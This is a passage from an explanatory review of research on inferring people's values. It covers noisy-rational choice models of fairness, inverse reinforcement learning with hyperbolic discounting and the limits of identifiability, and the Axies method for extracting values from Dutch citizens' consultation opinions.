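The weights probably exaggerate how single-minded people were. In one example, the four drinks were worth 5 and 8, 4 and 11, 12 and 2, and 3 and 4 to the two guests. Someone who weights the total and the worst-off guest equally would take the first drink, but the fitted model gives that choice a probability of 29 percent under her true weights and 33 percent if she cares only about the worst-off guest. Because the weights must add up to 1 and β is fixed, the model treats everyone as a very noisy chooser, and it can often fit a consistent person best by giving one rule all the weight. When Gates and colleagues fitted a single set of weights to everyone in each of the first four versions, the worst-off rule got a weight of exactly 1. A simpler comparison with random choices showed that people also did well on the total and on equality.

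The last version of the story uses an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who suggested judging a society without knowing one's own place in it. In this version, some participants described their choice as a gamble and others as the safe option, whereas participants in the other versions more often wrote "fair" or "balanced". A participant who might turn out to be the worst-off guest may protect that guest only because she dislikes risk.

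Another 45 people served the same two guests two or three times. In the example above, serving the 5-and-8 drink twice gives the guests totals of 10 and 16. Serving the 4-and-11 drink and then the 12-and-2 drink gives them 16 and 13, so the worse-off guest gets 13 instead of 10. An observer who saw only the second round would think the host favoured the first guest. When Gates and colleagues analysed the guests' totals across rounds, the worst-off rule best described 87 percent of those who served two drinks, compared with 58 percent when they analysed the first drink alone.

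Predictions were much less accurate for these combined choices. The model identified the right set of three drinks 10.9 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing. Sixty new participants then chose between totals that the researchers had added up for them, and accuracy rose to 60–72 percent, compared with about 17 percent for guessing. The participants in the repeated task may have had a clear rule but struggled with the arithmetic.

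Whether people follow the worst-off rule depends on the person and the setting. Gates and colleagues discuss a 1984 experiment by Yaari and Bar-Hillel in which people divided fruit between two recipients. When the recipients needed the fruit for their health, 82 percent of participants chose the division that was best for the worse-off one. When the recipients differed only in their tastes, 28 percent did so and 35 percent chose the greatest total. The hotel study also included only equally deserving guests, and never more than two of them.

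### When earlier allocations matter

The result of applying a rule of fairness may also change as goods are handed out. Chen, Williams and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, using an imaginary epidemic with a scarce cure. The cure goes to one of six groups at a time: the elderly, the medically vulnerable, caregivers, people who follow public-health advice, military personnel and essential workers. The groups overlap, so curing the elderly also cures many vulnerable people.

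The model gives each group a weight and a threshold:

reward = sum over groups of weight × (share of the group cured, up to the threshold)

Suppose someone gives caregivers a weight of 0.6 up to a threshold of 40 percent, and the elderly a weight of 0.4 up to 90 percent. When 20 percent of each group have the cure, curing another tenth of the caregivers adds 0.06 and curing another tenth of the elderly adds 0.04, so caregivers come first. Once 40 percent of caregivers have the cure, curing more of them adds nothing, so the same weights and thresholds now put the elderly first.

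Chen and colleagues recruited 33 people online. Each answered 20 questions, choosing which of two plans for the next three rounds of cures they found morally more acceptable and briefly explaining why. The questions showed how many people would be cured and how many would die under each plan. The program, like Peschl and colleagues', chose questions whose answers would be informative. This method needs fewer questions, but *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) cautions that its success depends on the program's assumptions about people's preferences and on how much people's answers vary.

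The participants disagreed a good deal. One wanted to cure the elderly and the medically vulnerable. Another objected to giving scarce medicine to people with fewer years left, and preferred essential workers. On average, caregivers came first when few people had the cure, while the elderly and those who followed health advice gained priority later. Chen and colleagues say their sample is too small for statistical significance.

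They measured predictive accuracy only on simulated respondents, for whom 20 questions gave reasonably good results. For real respondents, they compared the inferred priorities with the written explanations and found that the two generally agreed. This is a useful check, but it doesn't show how often the model would correctly predict a person's next choice.

The evidence that priorities change is weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues note that the average reward for each group rises and then levels off, as one would expect if further cures matter less and less, but with positive weights their formula allows only that shape or a straight line. The estimated threshold is also an average over the thresholds that remain plausible, so it may fall below 100 percent even for someone whose priorities never change.

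The formula also covers only part of what people might mean by taking the past into account. It counts how many members of each group have the cure, but not how many died while waiting, so someone who thinks a neglected group is owed something for its losses would not fit the model.

### Estimating one person with the help of a group

Twenty questions is a lot to ask of someone, and everyday life may offer an observer only a few telling choices. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, propose a way for children, or machines, to learn other people's values from such sparse evidence. They model a person's concern for others as follows, where s is the weight on herself:

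worth = s × own welfare + (1 − s) × sum of (weight on each other person × that person's welfare)

The weight a person gives to someone else comes from general principles, and the weights from every principle that applies are added together. For example, a woman might give 0.5 to kin, 0.2 to members of her own group and 0.1 to all people. Her brother, who falls under all three, gets 0.8, a neighbour from her group gets 0.3 and a stranger from elsewhere gets 0.1. An observer who has learned these weights can predict how she will treat a cousin she has never met. The full model adds two principles of reciprocity and an allowance for personal attachments.

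The observer also assumes that her weights come from a bell curve centred on her group's average, and estimates that average from everyone's choices. Her neighbours' choices therefore help the observer estimate her values.

Suppose the average weight on strangers in her group is 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Her own few choices suggest 0.70, but with a standard error of 0.20. The combined estimate is:

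estimate = group average + k × (her own figure − group average)

k = group variance ÷ (group variance + error variance) = 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2

This gives 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.38. The method has corrected a large error if she is a typical member of the group whose few choices happened to look generous, but it has hidden most of the difference if she really cares about strangers much more than her neighbours do. The pull towards the group weakens with more evidence. Sixteen times as many choices would cut the standard error to 0.05 and raise the estimate to 0.62.

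The estimate also depends on which group the observer puts her in. In a group with the same spread but an average of 0.60, the same choices would give an estimate of 0.62 instead of 0.38. Two people who behaved identically can therefore appear to have quite different values because the observer put them in different groups.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the method only on simulated people. Twenty simulated people in two groups made between 500 and 2,000 decisions about whom to benefit, and the learner mostly observed its own relatives and group members. It quickly inferred their values but remained uncertain about the other group's. Friendship can also mislead the observer, as with Ana's loyalty to Ben, because someone who helps a few outsiders may just have friends among them.

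Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, applied the same idea to real people. They used answers from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The program learned from eight of each visitor's answers and predicted the other five. Its predictions improved as it learned from more visitors, up to 128, while those of a version that treated each visitor separately did not. Accuracy was averaged over all visitors, so predictions could have improved for typical visitors but worsened for unusual ones.

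People who design aid programmes face a similar shortage of data. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model of how people allocate humanitarian aid. The model has passed 16 planned checks on a simulated population but has not yet been trained on data from real people. In the real study, which will be much smaller, Nowak plans to compare the model with a method that combines individual and group data, as Kim and colleagues' program does.

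### An action or a statement?

The studies by Gates and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues both seem closer to surveys of moral opinions than to records of conduct. Gates and colleagues describe their participants' choices as behaviour and contrast them with what people say they do, but the participants didn't actually serve drinks, and they were paid between $2.50 and $3 whatever they chose. Chen and colleagues asked participants directly which plan was morally more acceptable. The same people might allocate differently with real recipients in front of them.

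That makes the choices weak evidence of displayed values, but they can still be evidence of held ones. Twenty forced choices show how a person trades fairness against efficiency, which she doesn't reveal by saying she values both. The researchers also know which options she had and what she believed each would do. The lack of personal sacrifice matters less here than it would for a donation, since a nurse who allocates hospital beds doesn't give up her own bed either. But the nurse has to face the patients who go without, unlike an online participant.

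Even so, the inferred rule may not be the participant's reason. In the hotel study, many people explained their choices with words like "equal" and "balanced", but the model identified equality as the main rule for at most 6 percent of participants in any version of the first experiment. Drinks that scored well on equality usually scored well for the worst-off guest too, so the model could classify people who meant to treat the guests equally as prioritising the worst-off guest. Others may just have avoided the smallest number in the table.

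People's answers also vary from day to day. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, 52 participants almost always repeated their answers to easy cases, but departed from their usual answer to controversial ones 12 to 14 percent of the time. These departures were most common when the two patients' scores were close, as the noisy-rational model predicts, so people may still have stable values.

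They do make a single session a poor basis for describing someone. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a simple weighted model to each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Models of the same person on different days agreed 83 percent of the time. Models of different people agreed 78 percent of the time, but these were fitted to all of each person's sessions and so had more data. Some disagreement comes from the fitting, because models of a simulated person who followed one fixed rule agreed only 89 percent of the time.

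Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about similar kidney cases. Half used thresholds or other rules that a fixed weight per feature cannot express, which gives some support to Chen and colleagues' approach. Six were unsure of their judgments, and four changed their opinions during the interview. For those four, the questions may have helped form the values the researchers wanted to measure.

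## A walk past the doughnut shop: mistakes, temptation and what can be inferred at all

The noisy-rational choice model treats people's mistakes as random, so they tend to cancel out over many choices, but mistakes that follow a pattern don't. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

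In their main example, a woman going to lunch takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, but turns off near the end and goes into a doughnut shop. The same chain has another branch slightly closer to where she started. If she wanted a doughnut, she should have gone to the closer branch, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. A standard model has to treat part of the walk as random error. If she has doughnuts more often than not, it will infer that she prefers them.

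### How the shop wins

Evans and colleagues explain the walk by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward is worth less the longer the person has to wait for it:

present worth = worth on arrival ÷ (1 + k × delay)

The number k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1 and the delay in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 to her today, so she takes $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so she prefers to wait for the larger sum. When the 30th day comes, she faces the first choice again and takes the $100.

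The same thing can happen on the way to lunch. In this invented example, a doughnut is worth 10, a café meal is worth 18, k is 1 and the delay is the number of blocks left to walk.

| Where she is | Doughnut | Café meal |
|---|---|---|
| At the start (shop 6 blocks away, café 8) | 10 ÷ 7 = 1.43 | 18 ÷ 9 = 2.00 |
| At the corner, after 5 blocks (shop 1 block away, café 3) | 10 ÷ 2 = 5.00 | 18 ÷ 4 = 4.50 |

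At the start, the café is also worth more than the other doughnut branch, which is five blocks away in another direction and worth 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67. By the corner, the doughnut is worth more than the café.

Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, in which each block of delay removes the same fraction of a reward's worth. If that fraction is a tenth, the two extra blocks to the café reduce the meal from 18 to 14.6, compared with 10 for the doughnut. The ratio between them is the same wherever she is standing, so she never changes her mind. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

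The walker is a naive planner, who expects to value things later as she values them now. A sophisticated planner with the same tastes knows she would give in at the corner. If a nine-block detour avoids the shop, she takes it, because the meal is then worth 18 ÷ 10 = 1.80 to her at the start. If the detour is eleven blocks, the meal is worth only 1.50, and she goes straight to the nearer doughnut branch.

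Skalse and Abate add a third type, the resolute planner, who sticks to the original plan. In their example, joining a gym is worth −1 point, exercising one step later is worth −16, and the benefits one step after that are worth 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0. The resolute planner joins and exercises, the naive planner joins and goes home, and the sophisticated planner never joins. All three have the same rewards, but an observer might think that only the resolute planner cares about fitness.

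### Comparing the program with human judges

Evans and colleagues' program models walkers with different tastes, beliefs, impatience and amounts of random error, who may be naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. It uses Bayes' rule to work out which combinations of these traits best explain a walk. If a walker knows what is open, likes both branches equally and still ends up at the doughnut shop, the program infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, the café meal must be worth more to her than a doughnut, but not much more. With the invented distances above, the meal must be worth between 15 and 20, because below 15 she would have gone to the nearer branch and above 20 she would have walked on past the corner.

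The walker may also be wrong about what is open. If she thought the nearer branch was closed, she may have wanted a doughnut all along. Someone who takes the detour to the café may have been heading for a noodle shop on the way, not knowing it was closed. In an essay for the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who walks to a café without knowing it has closed. A program that assumes she knew will infer that she wanted a walk and miss her preference for the café.

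In three experiments, Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same kinds of walks. The 120 participants in the first knew that the walker had accurate information and had seen her choose the café on two earlier days. They found it most plausible that she had given in to temptation on one walk and avoided it on the other. The 71 people in the second had no such background and wrote their own explanations, which mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The program's rating for temptation was also lower, because temptation explains the walks only if the worths fall within a narrow range.

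In the third experiment, 50 people saw the same walker have doughnuts twice and eat at the café once, after taking the detour. The program gave a 59 percent probability that she preferred the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. Of the participants, 54 percent said she preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. That is compatible with an even split, so it is weak evidence that most people think she prefers the café even though she had doughnuts more often, but it does suggest that people don't just count meals.

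The walkers were drawings on a grid, so they had no real preferences to check the program's answers against. The experiments tested whether the program reasons like people, and Evans and colleagues say researchers need other standards. The program also assumes that a walker always plans the same way, an assumption that Abdel Sadek and colleagues find throughout earlier work of this kind. This may not hold for a real walker, who might give in on Monday and take the detour on Tuesday because she has learned something about herself.

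"Prefers the café" here means that the café is worth more to her before discounting. The program therefore treats her plan at the start as her real preference and her choice at the corner as a lapse. That seems right for the smoker who wants to quit, but less obviously right for someone who plans lunch at the café out of guilt and then has the doughnut she wanted. Her walk shows both preferences, but not which one she would endorse on reflection.

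### Can a program learn the mistakes too?

Evans and colleagues had to tell their program which kinds of mistakes to consider. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a program can't separate people's mistakes from their values by observing behaviour alone.

They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The planner is whatever turns a reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to work out both parts. Here are four pairs that explain why the walker turned towards the doughnut shop at the corner:

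| Planner | Worth of doughnut | Worth of café meal |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best option | 1 | 0 |
| Always takes the worst option | −1 | 0 |
| Turns towards the shop whatever the options are worth | 0 | 0 |
| Discounts hyperbolically and is naive | 10 | 18 |

The second walker dislikes doughnuts and gets everything backwards. She is absurd, but she behaves exactly like the first.

Every pair has an opposite of this kind. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that, given a reward function R, does what p would do given −R. If −p is given −R, the two minus signs cancel, and it behaves exactly as p does given R. The two pairs produce the same behaviour in every situation, so further observation can't separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. More generally, *any* reward function fits any behaviour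 if the planner is allowed to ignore rewards and always produce that behaviour.

People with opposite aims can behave alike while both acting sensibly. In another of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls his bet instead of folding. She may want to win money, and think from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he is ahead. Her rewards in the two cases are exact opposites.

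### Why the simplest explanation is no help

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the evidence, a principle known as Occam's razor. It seems as if this should rule out the walker who gets everything backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any pair that fits the behaviour can be turned into a description of the behaviour by adding one short instruction: apply the planner to the reward function. So no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
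2. A description of the behaviour can be turned into an absurd pair almost as easily. One planner always does exactly this, and every reward is zero. Another takes whatever pays most immediately, and the reward is 1 for each thing the person actually does and 0 for everything else.
3. These absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. Reversing a sensible pair takes only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

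They also argue, without proving it, that a sensible pair is considerably more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the strength of each of a person's biases. In one study they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to include such details. Even if this part of the argument is wrong, we still can't use simplicity to tell a sensible pair from its opposite.

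The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct pair is a single symbol, but they would need to know the correct pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which operations like adding a minus sign are short.

We rule out the idea that people systematically pursue what they hate because of what we already believe about people, not because of how they behave. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs "normative assumptions" and compare their result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is never settle by themselves what ought to be. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies a similar objection to AI systems that learn their goals by IRL. It also objects that a system that is uncertain about which utility function a person has still assumes that the person has one.

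### Assumptions that might be enough

People judge each other's values and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. A program could use these assumptions too. Evans and colleagues' program assumes that no walker takes the worst option on purpose. Researchers continue to add psychological detail, as in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), which concerns people whose foresight varies with the situation.

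People don't share all of their assumptions, however. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A program built on one group's idea of a mistake might misread another group's values.

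Another approach starts with tasks where the observer already knows what the person wants. Suppose researchers pay the walker $18 for reaching one door and $10 for reaching another. If she takes the larger sum when the doors are equally close, she isn't choosing the option she wants less. If she turns off at the $10 door whenever she passes it, the researchers can measure how strongly she is tempted and allow for that when they watch her choose lunch. This works only if she wants the money as much as they assume and plans the same way for lunch as for money.

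*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes this general approach, training a program to infer rewards directly from behaviour that may be far from optimal. In earlier work, Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour in several similar tasks. They found this difficult without prior knowledge, according to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022).

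The observer could also ask the walker where she meant to eat. Her answer is one more piece of behaviour, and someone who gets everything backwards might say the opposite of what she means. The modest assumption that people usually try to tell the truth deals with that problem. A more practical worry is that people's judgments of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people have blind spots about their own biases, as Armstrong and Mindermann note. The observer therefore shouldn't treat her answer as final, but it is still useful evidence. If she says she meant to go to the café and regrets the doughnut, that supports the temptation story much more directly than another week of watching her walk.

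### Small errors in the model of a person

Any assumptions about how people choose will be at least slightly wrong. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans (Evans also worked on the doughnut study) describe several ways this can mislead an observer. The observer may think a person had an option she didn't have, like the care worker's other job offer. If a pilot hits an attacker by reflex, the observer has to decide whether this counts as an action that shows his values. The observer may also conclude that someone who keeps forgetting her password enjoys resetting it.

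They also simulated a woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. A rational person would do the task straight away or not at all. After she had put it off for six days, a program that modelled her as rational apart from random noise gave a very high probability that the task wasn't worth the effort to her. When she finally did it, the program attributed all her behaviour to noise, and its estimate of how much she cared returned to about where it had started. A program that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

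A program can make such mistakes and still predict behaviour accurately. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the 100th. A program based on the assumption that she enjoys boring work will predict her behaviour correctly 99 percent of the time. A program based on her actual goal, but with a slightly wrong model of how the work leads to it, may do worse. If researchers choose the program that predicts better, they could pick the one that is wrong about her values.

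*Human irrationality* (2021) compares the harm done by people's biases with the harm done by misunderstanding those biases. When a program had the correct model of a person's irrationality, the irrationality sometimes helped it infer the rewards. Assuming noisy-rational choice in every case did much more damage than the biases themselves. In one example, a walker who looks at most four steps ahead takes a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further off. A program that assumes she saw both will infer that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

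Hong and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, a nearly correct model of a person can give a badly wrong estimate of the person's rewards. Suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and an observer wants to know whether she likes high or low numbers. She picks 1, so he concludes that she likes high ones. But she may like low numbers and also have a fixation on numbers extremely close to 1. The fixation covers such a tiny range that it hardly changes her behaviour overall, so his model of her would be almost right but his conclusion completely wrong. Hong and colleagues prove that errors like this are possible whenever actions can vary continuously, however small the error in the model.

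They consider such cases contrived, because the person's quirk has to match exactly the actions that the observer happens to see. Under further conditions, they prove a more encouraging result:

average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average difference between assumed and actual behaviour

Here c is larger if a small change in the person's rewards makes her observed actions much less likely. The main condition is roughly that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues found that even a nearly optimal walker on a grid of nine squares can violate this condition, though it sounds reasonable. They also assume that the rewards would be identifiable if the model were right.

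To test this with real players, the researchers recorded ten people playing a version of Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. A program then had to infer where the pad was from how they played. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the program's model of the players more accurate, its error in locating the pad shrank. This supports the view that more accurate models of people lead to better inferences, though the test was easy in two ways. The models were mixtures of a near-perfect pilot and the players' real behaviour, so each change moved the model directly towards that behaviour. The program also had to find only one number, which is much easier than inferring a value system.

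### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes about a person an observer can safely make. They count a mistake as safe only if the inferred rewards lead to exactly the same best behaviour as the true ones.

A mistake about β, which sets how closely choices follow the worth of the options, does no harm because it only rescales the rewards (*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). An observer who assumes noisy-rational choice can also be wrong about the shape of the noise, as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. The tempted walker doesn't meet this condition, since she may turn off at the corner every time. An observer who assumes that people choose perfectly has no room for error.

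Mistakes about how strongly a person discounts the future, or about what her actions lead to, are more serious, because none of the standard models guarantees the right result if the observer makes either one. Skalse and Abate find this surprising for discounting, because researchers often choose the discount rate rather arbitrarily. They expected a nearly correct rate to give nearly correct results, but left this for later work. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how large the errors can be and concludes that very mild mistakes in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards.

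This is compatible with what Hong and colleagues found, though it sounds like the opposite. Skalse and Abate look at what can go wrong in general, while Hong and colleagues' guarantee holds only under their conditions. To rely on the guarantee, a researcher has to show that those conditions hold for the people being studied, which will be difficult for anything as complex as moral values.

Temptation limits what an observer can infer even if the observer understands it perfectly. In their work on non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate prove that unlimited observation of a hyperbolic discounter generally can't determine what she would do if she discounted exponentially or not at all. Suppose the walker can have a doughnut worth 16 immediately or walk one block to the café, with k = 1, which halves the value of the meal there. Perhaps the walk is worth nothing to her and the meal is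 worth 18, so the café option is worth 18 ÷ 2 = 9. Or perhaps she enjoys the walk, which is worth 4 straight away, and the meal is worth 10, so the café option is worth 4 + 10 ÷ 2 = 9. She behaves the same way in both cases. Without discounting, the café option would be worth 18 in the first case, and she would prefer it to the doughnut, but it would be worth only 14 in the second, and she would still prefer the doughnut.

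Evans and colleagues narrow the possibilities by attaching rewards to the restaurants, but that is another assumption about the walker's preferences. If she enjoys the streets, their method would overestimate how much she likes the café.

### When the observer and the person see different things

People also simplify the world when they plan, and may overlook options that an observer takes for granted. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, call this simplified picture a construal. In their example, Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a family bakery to a fast-food place. The bakery is in a courtyard surrounded by buildings. She doesn't realise that some of the buildings are unlocked and she could walk through them, so she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who knows about the unlocked doors will infer that she prefers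 fast food.

In mathematical terms, this is a false belief about what an action leads to, which is one of the mistakes that Skalse and Abate found so damaging. Rane and colleagues give an upper limit on the loss to someone who acts on rewards inferred this way. It is proportional to the largest reward, to the difference between the real and imagined worlds, and to γ ÷ (1 − γ)², where γ is the share of its value that a reward keeps after one step of delay. That last factor is 2 when γ is 0.5, and 90 when γ is 0.9, so a misunderstanding can cause a much larger loss when people plan far ahead.

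The researchers tested the idea with mazes in which some squares looked like walls but were shortcuts. In the hardest case, a simulated walker preferred a pink goal to a yellow one but didn't notice the shortcuts, so it could reach the pink goal in only one maze out of three. A program that inferred only rewards assigned a high probability to the walker preferring yellow. Another program, which also accounted for whether the walker had noticed the shortcuts, correctly inferred that it preferred pink.

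Of 100 people who watched the same walks, 70 percent also got the hardest case right, compared with 98 or 99 percent in the three easier ones. But the researchers had told them in the instructions that some walkers might not notice the shortcuts, and had built the same possibility into the successful program. Outside a maze, an observer would have to work out which of many features a person might have missed. Rane and colleagues mention people who don't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible. An observer might conclude that they don't want the money or are too proud to take it.

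## Finding the values in citizens' written opinions

People's actions often don't show which features of a situation they noticed, but a sentence of explanation may. Governments that consult citizens online collect thousands of these explanations. To use them, someone has to decide which values to look for and then find those values in the text. Both steps depend on a reader's judgement, so some of the values found may come from the reader rather than the citizens.

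### Building a list from opinions

*Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for turning a collection of opinions about one decision into a list of context-specific values. A small group of annotators read the opinions and name the values behind them, first alone and then together.

A large collection holds far more opinions than anyone can read, and many of them repeat each other, so a program picks what each annotator reads next. It uses a language model called Sentence-BERT to turn every opinion into a list of 768 numbers, which lets it calculate how far apart two opinions are in meaning. It then picks the opinion whose nearest neighbour among those the group has already read is furthest away. In this invented example, the group has read one opinion about lonely grandparents and one about the economy:

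| Unread opinion | Distance from "grandparents" | Distance from "economy" | Distance from the nearer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| My mother sees nobody any more | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Young people should be free to take risks | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| My café is going bankrupt | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The program shows the second opinion. The third is furthest from the grandparents, but it mostly repeats the opinion about the economy.

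After reading each opinion, the annotator can add a value with some keywords or change an earlier value. One citizen who wanted nursing homes to admit visitors again wrote that "loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona". An annotator might add the value "mental health", a phrase the citizen never used, with "loneliness" as a keyword. The program suggests more keywords, and from then on it avoids showing this annotator opinions close to that value. Annotators stop when several opinions in a row lead to no changes in their lists of values.

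The group then combines the lists. The program shows the two most similar values first, and the annotators who proposed them explain what they meant. The group can merge the two, reword them or keep them separate. Finally, the annotators write a defining goal for each value, describing what someone who holds it wants in this context. For "economic prosperity", the goal is being able to afford what you need.

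Because the program looks for unusual opinions, the list shows which values occur but not how common they are. The program may also miss a value when two opinions differ only in their reasons. "Reopen the cafés, people are lonely" and "reopen the cafés, people are going broke" are worded similarly, so the program may never show the second to an annotator who has read the first. Liscio and colleagues did not measure how much the program's selection helps, leaving that to later work.

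### Two collections and four lists

The opinions came from two Dutch consultations in the spring of 2020. Participants saw a fixed set of policy options and their effects, advised the government which to choose within its limits, and could add a written reason for each choice. About 30,000 people took part in the first, which asked how to relax the COVID-19 lockdown, and left 59,461 usable opinions. In the second, 1,376 residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality in the north, advised on its future energy policy and left 3,221 opinions. A program translated the opinions into English because some of the annotators were not fluent in Dutch.

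The six annotators were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers who worked on values. They formed two groups of three, and each group made one list per collection. Each annotator spent a little over an hour reading per collection. Even at ten seconds per opinion, an annotator would have read only about 400 of the 59,461 in that time. Each group spent just under two hours on the merging.

The groups ended up with 11 and 9 values for COVID-19, and 14 and 13 for energy. Here is part of each list, with similar values side by side in the first four rows:

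| COVID-19, group 1 | COVID-19, group 2 | Energy, group 1 | Energy, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic prosperity | Economic security | Landscape preservation | Nature and landscape |
| Safety | Safety and health | Planning for rainy days | Technical reliability |
| Autonomy | Autonomy | Equal opportunities | Fairness |
| Well-being | Mental health | Regional benefits | Local benefit |
| Nuclear family | Conformity | Energy independence | Free market economy |
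| Feasibility | Acceptance of misbehaviour | Distrust | Inevitability |

Not everything here is a value in the sense of a standard for judging and acting. Feasibility is a condition a policy has to meet, and inevitability sounds more like a belief about the future. Citizens do give both as reasons, but a resident who writes that wind turbines are coming anyway hasn't told us what she wants.

To test the lists, Liscio and colleagues asked two graduate students with a background in policy to rate every value from 1 to 5 on whether knowing citizens' preferences about it would help them make policy, first on COVID-19 and then on energy. The raters did not know which list a value came from. For the COVID-19 values, a randomly chosen rating for COVID-19 policy was higher than a randomly chosen rating for energy policy 94 percent of the time, counting ties as half. For the energy values, the rating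 for energy policy was higher 91 percent of the time.

Another 52 people, recruited online, found most of the values clear, giving average ratings of 4.41 out of 5 for the COVID-19 values and 4.11 for the energy values. Only "distrust" scored below 3. Its name doesn't make clear its defining goal, which is that governments and large companies should not be in charge of solving citizens' problems.

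The same people labelled 100 opinions from each collection, some using the first group's list and some the second's. This let the researchers measure how far two values overlap:

overlap = opinions labelled with both values ÷ opinions labelled with either

If 10 opinions get "economic prosperity", 8 get "economic security" and 6 get both, the overlap is the 6 shared opinions divided by the 12 that got either value, or 0.5. Every value overlapped with at least one on the other group's list, which Liscio and colleagues take as a sign that the method gives consistent results. This is a weak test, because a single shared opinion is enough to pass it. The two groups were also very alike, since all six annotators were highly educated, lived in the Netherlands and were between 20 and 35. A group of retired farmers from Súdwest-Fryslân might have produced a different list. In their later paper on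 value inference, Liscio and colleagues concede that the method involves citizens only passively, and say that a representative set of them should help make the list.

### General values on the same opinions

A ready-made list would save all this work. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022), in *What values should an agent align with?*, tested whether Schwartz's ten general values would do as well. The same two policy raters scored all the values again, this time with Schwartz's mixed in. The table converts the effect sizes in *What Values should an Agent Align with?* into the chance that a randomly chosen value of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen value of another, again counting ties as half:

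| Comparison | For COVID-19 policy | For energy policy |
|---|---|---|
| Value made for this context beats one made for the other | 91% | 93% |
| Value made for this context beats a Schwartz value | 83% | 96% |
| Value made for the other context beats a Schwartz value | 27% | 54% |

For energy policy, the general values were about as useful as a list of values made for a pandemic. They were more useful for COVID-19 policy, probably because the lockdown affected so much of life. With only two raters, individual scores are not very stable. In 2021 the raters scored "care" below 3 for COVID-19 policy, while in 2022 the only COVID-19 value below 3 was "control".

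Twenty more people then labelled the 200 opinions with Schwartz's values. They found fewer values per opinion and agreed with each other less than the people who used the context-specific lists. Their agreement was poor on average, and it reached the level statisticians call fair for only two of Schwartz's values. Agreement reached that level for many of the context-specific values and was much higher for a few, though it was low overall for every list. A longer list gives people more to choose from, which may have helped the energy values, but the COVID-19 lists were about as long as Schwartz's.

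People rated Schwartz's values as clearer than the energy values and about as clear as the COVID-19 values. They apparently understood a value such as "security" but disagreed about whether a given sentence about wind turbines expressed it.

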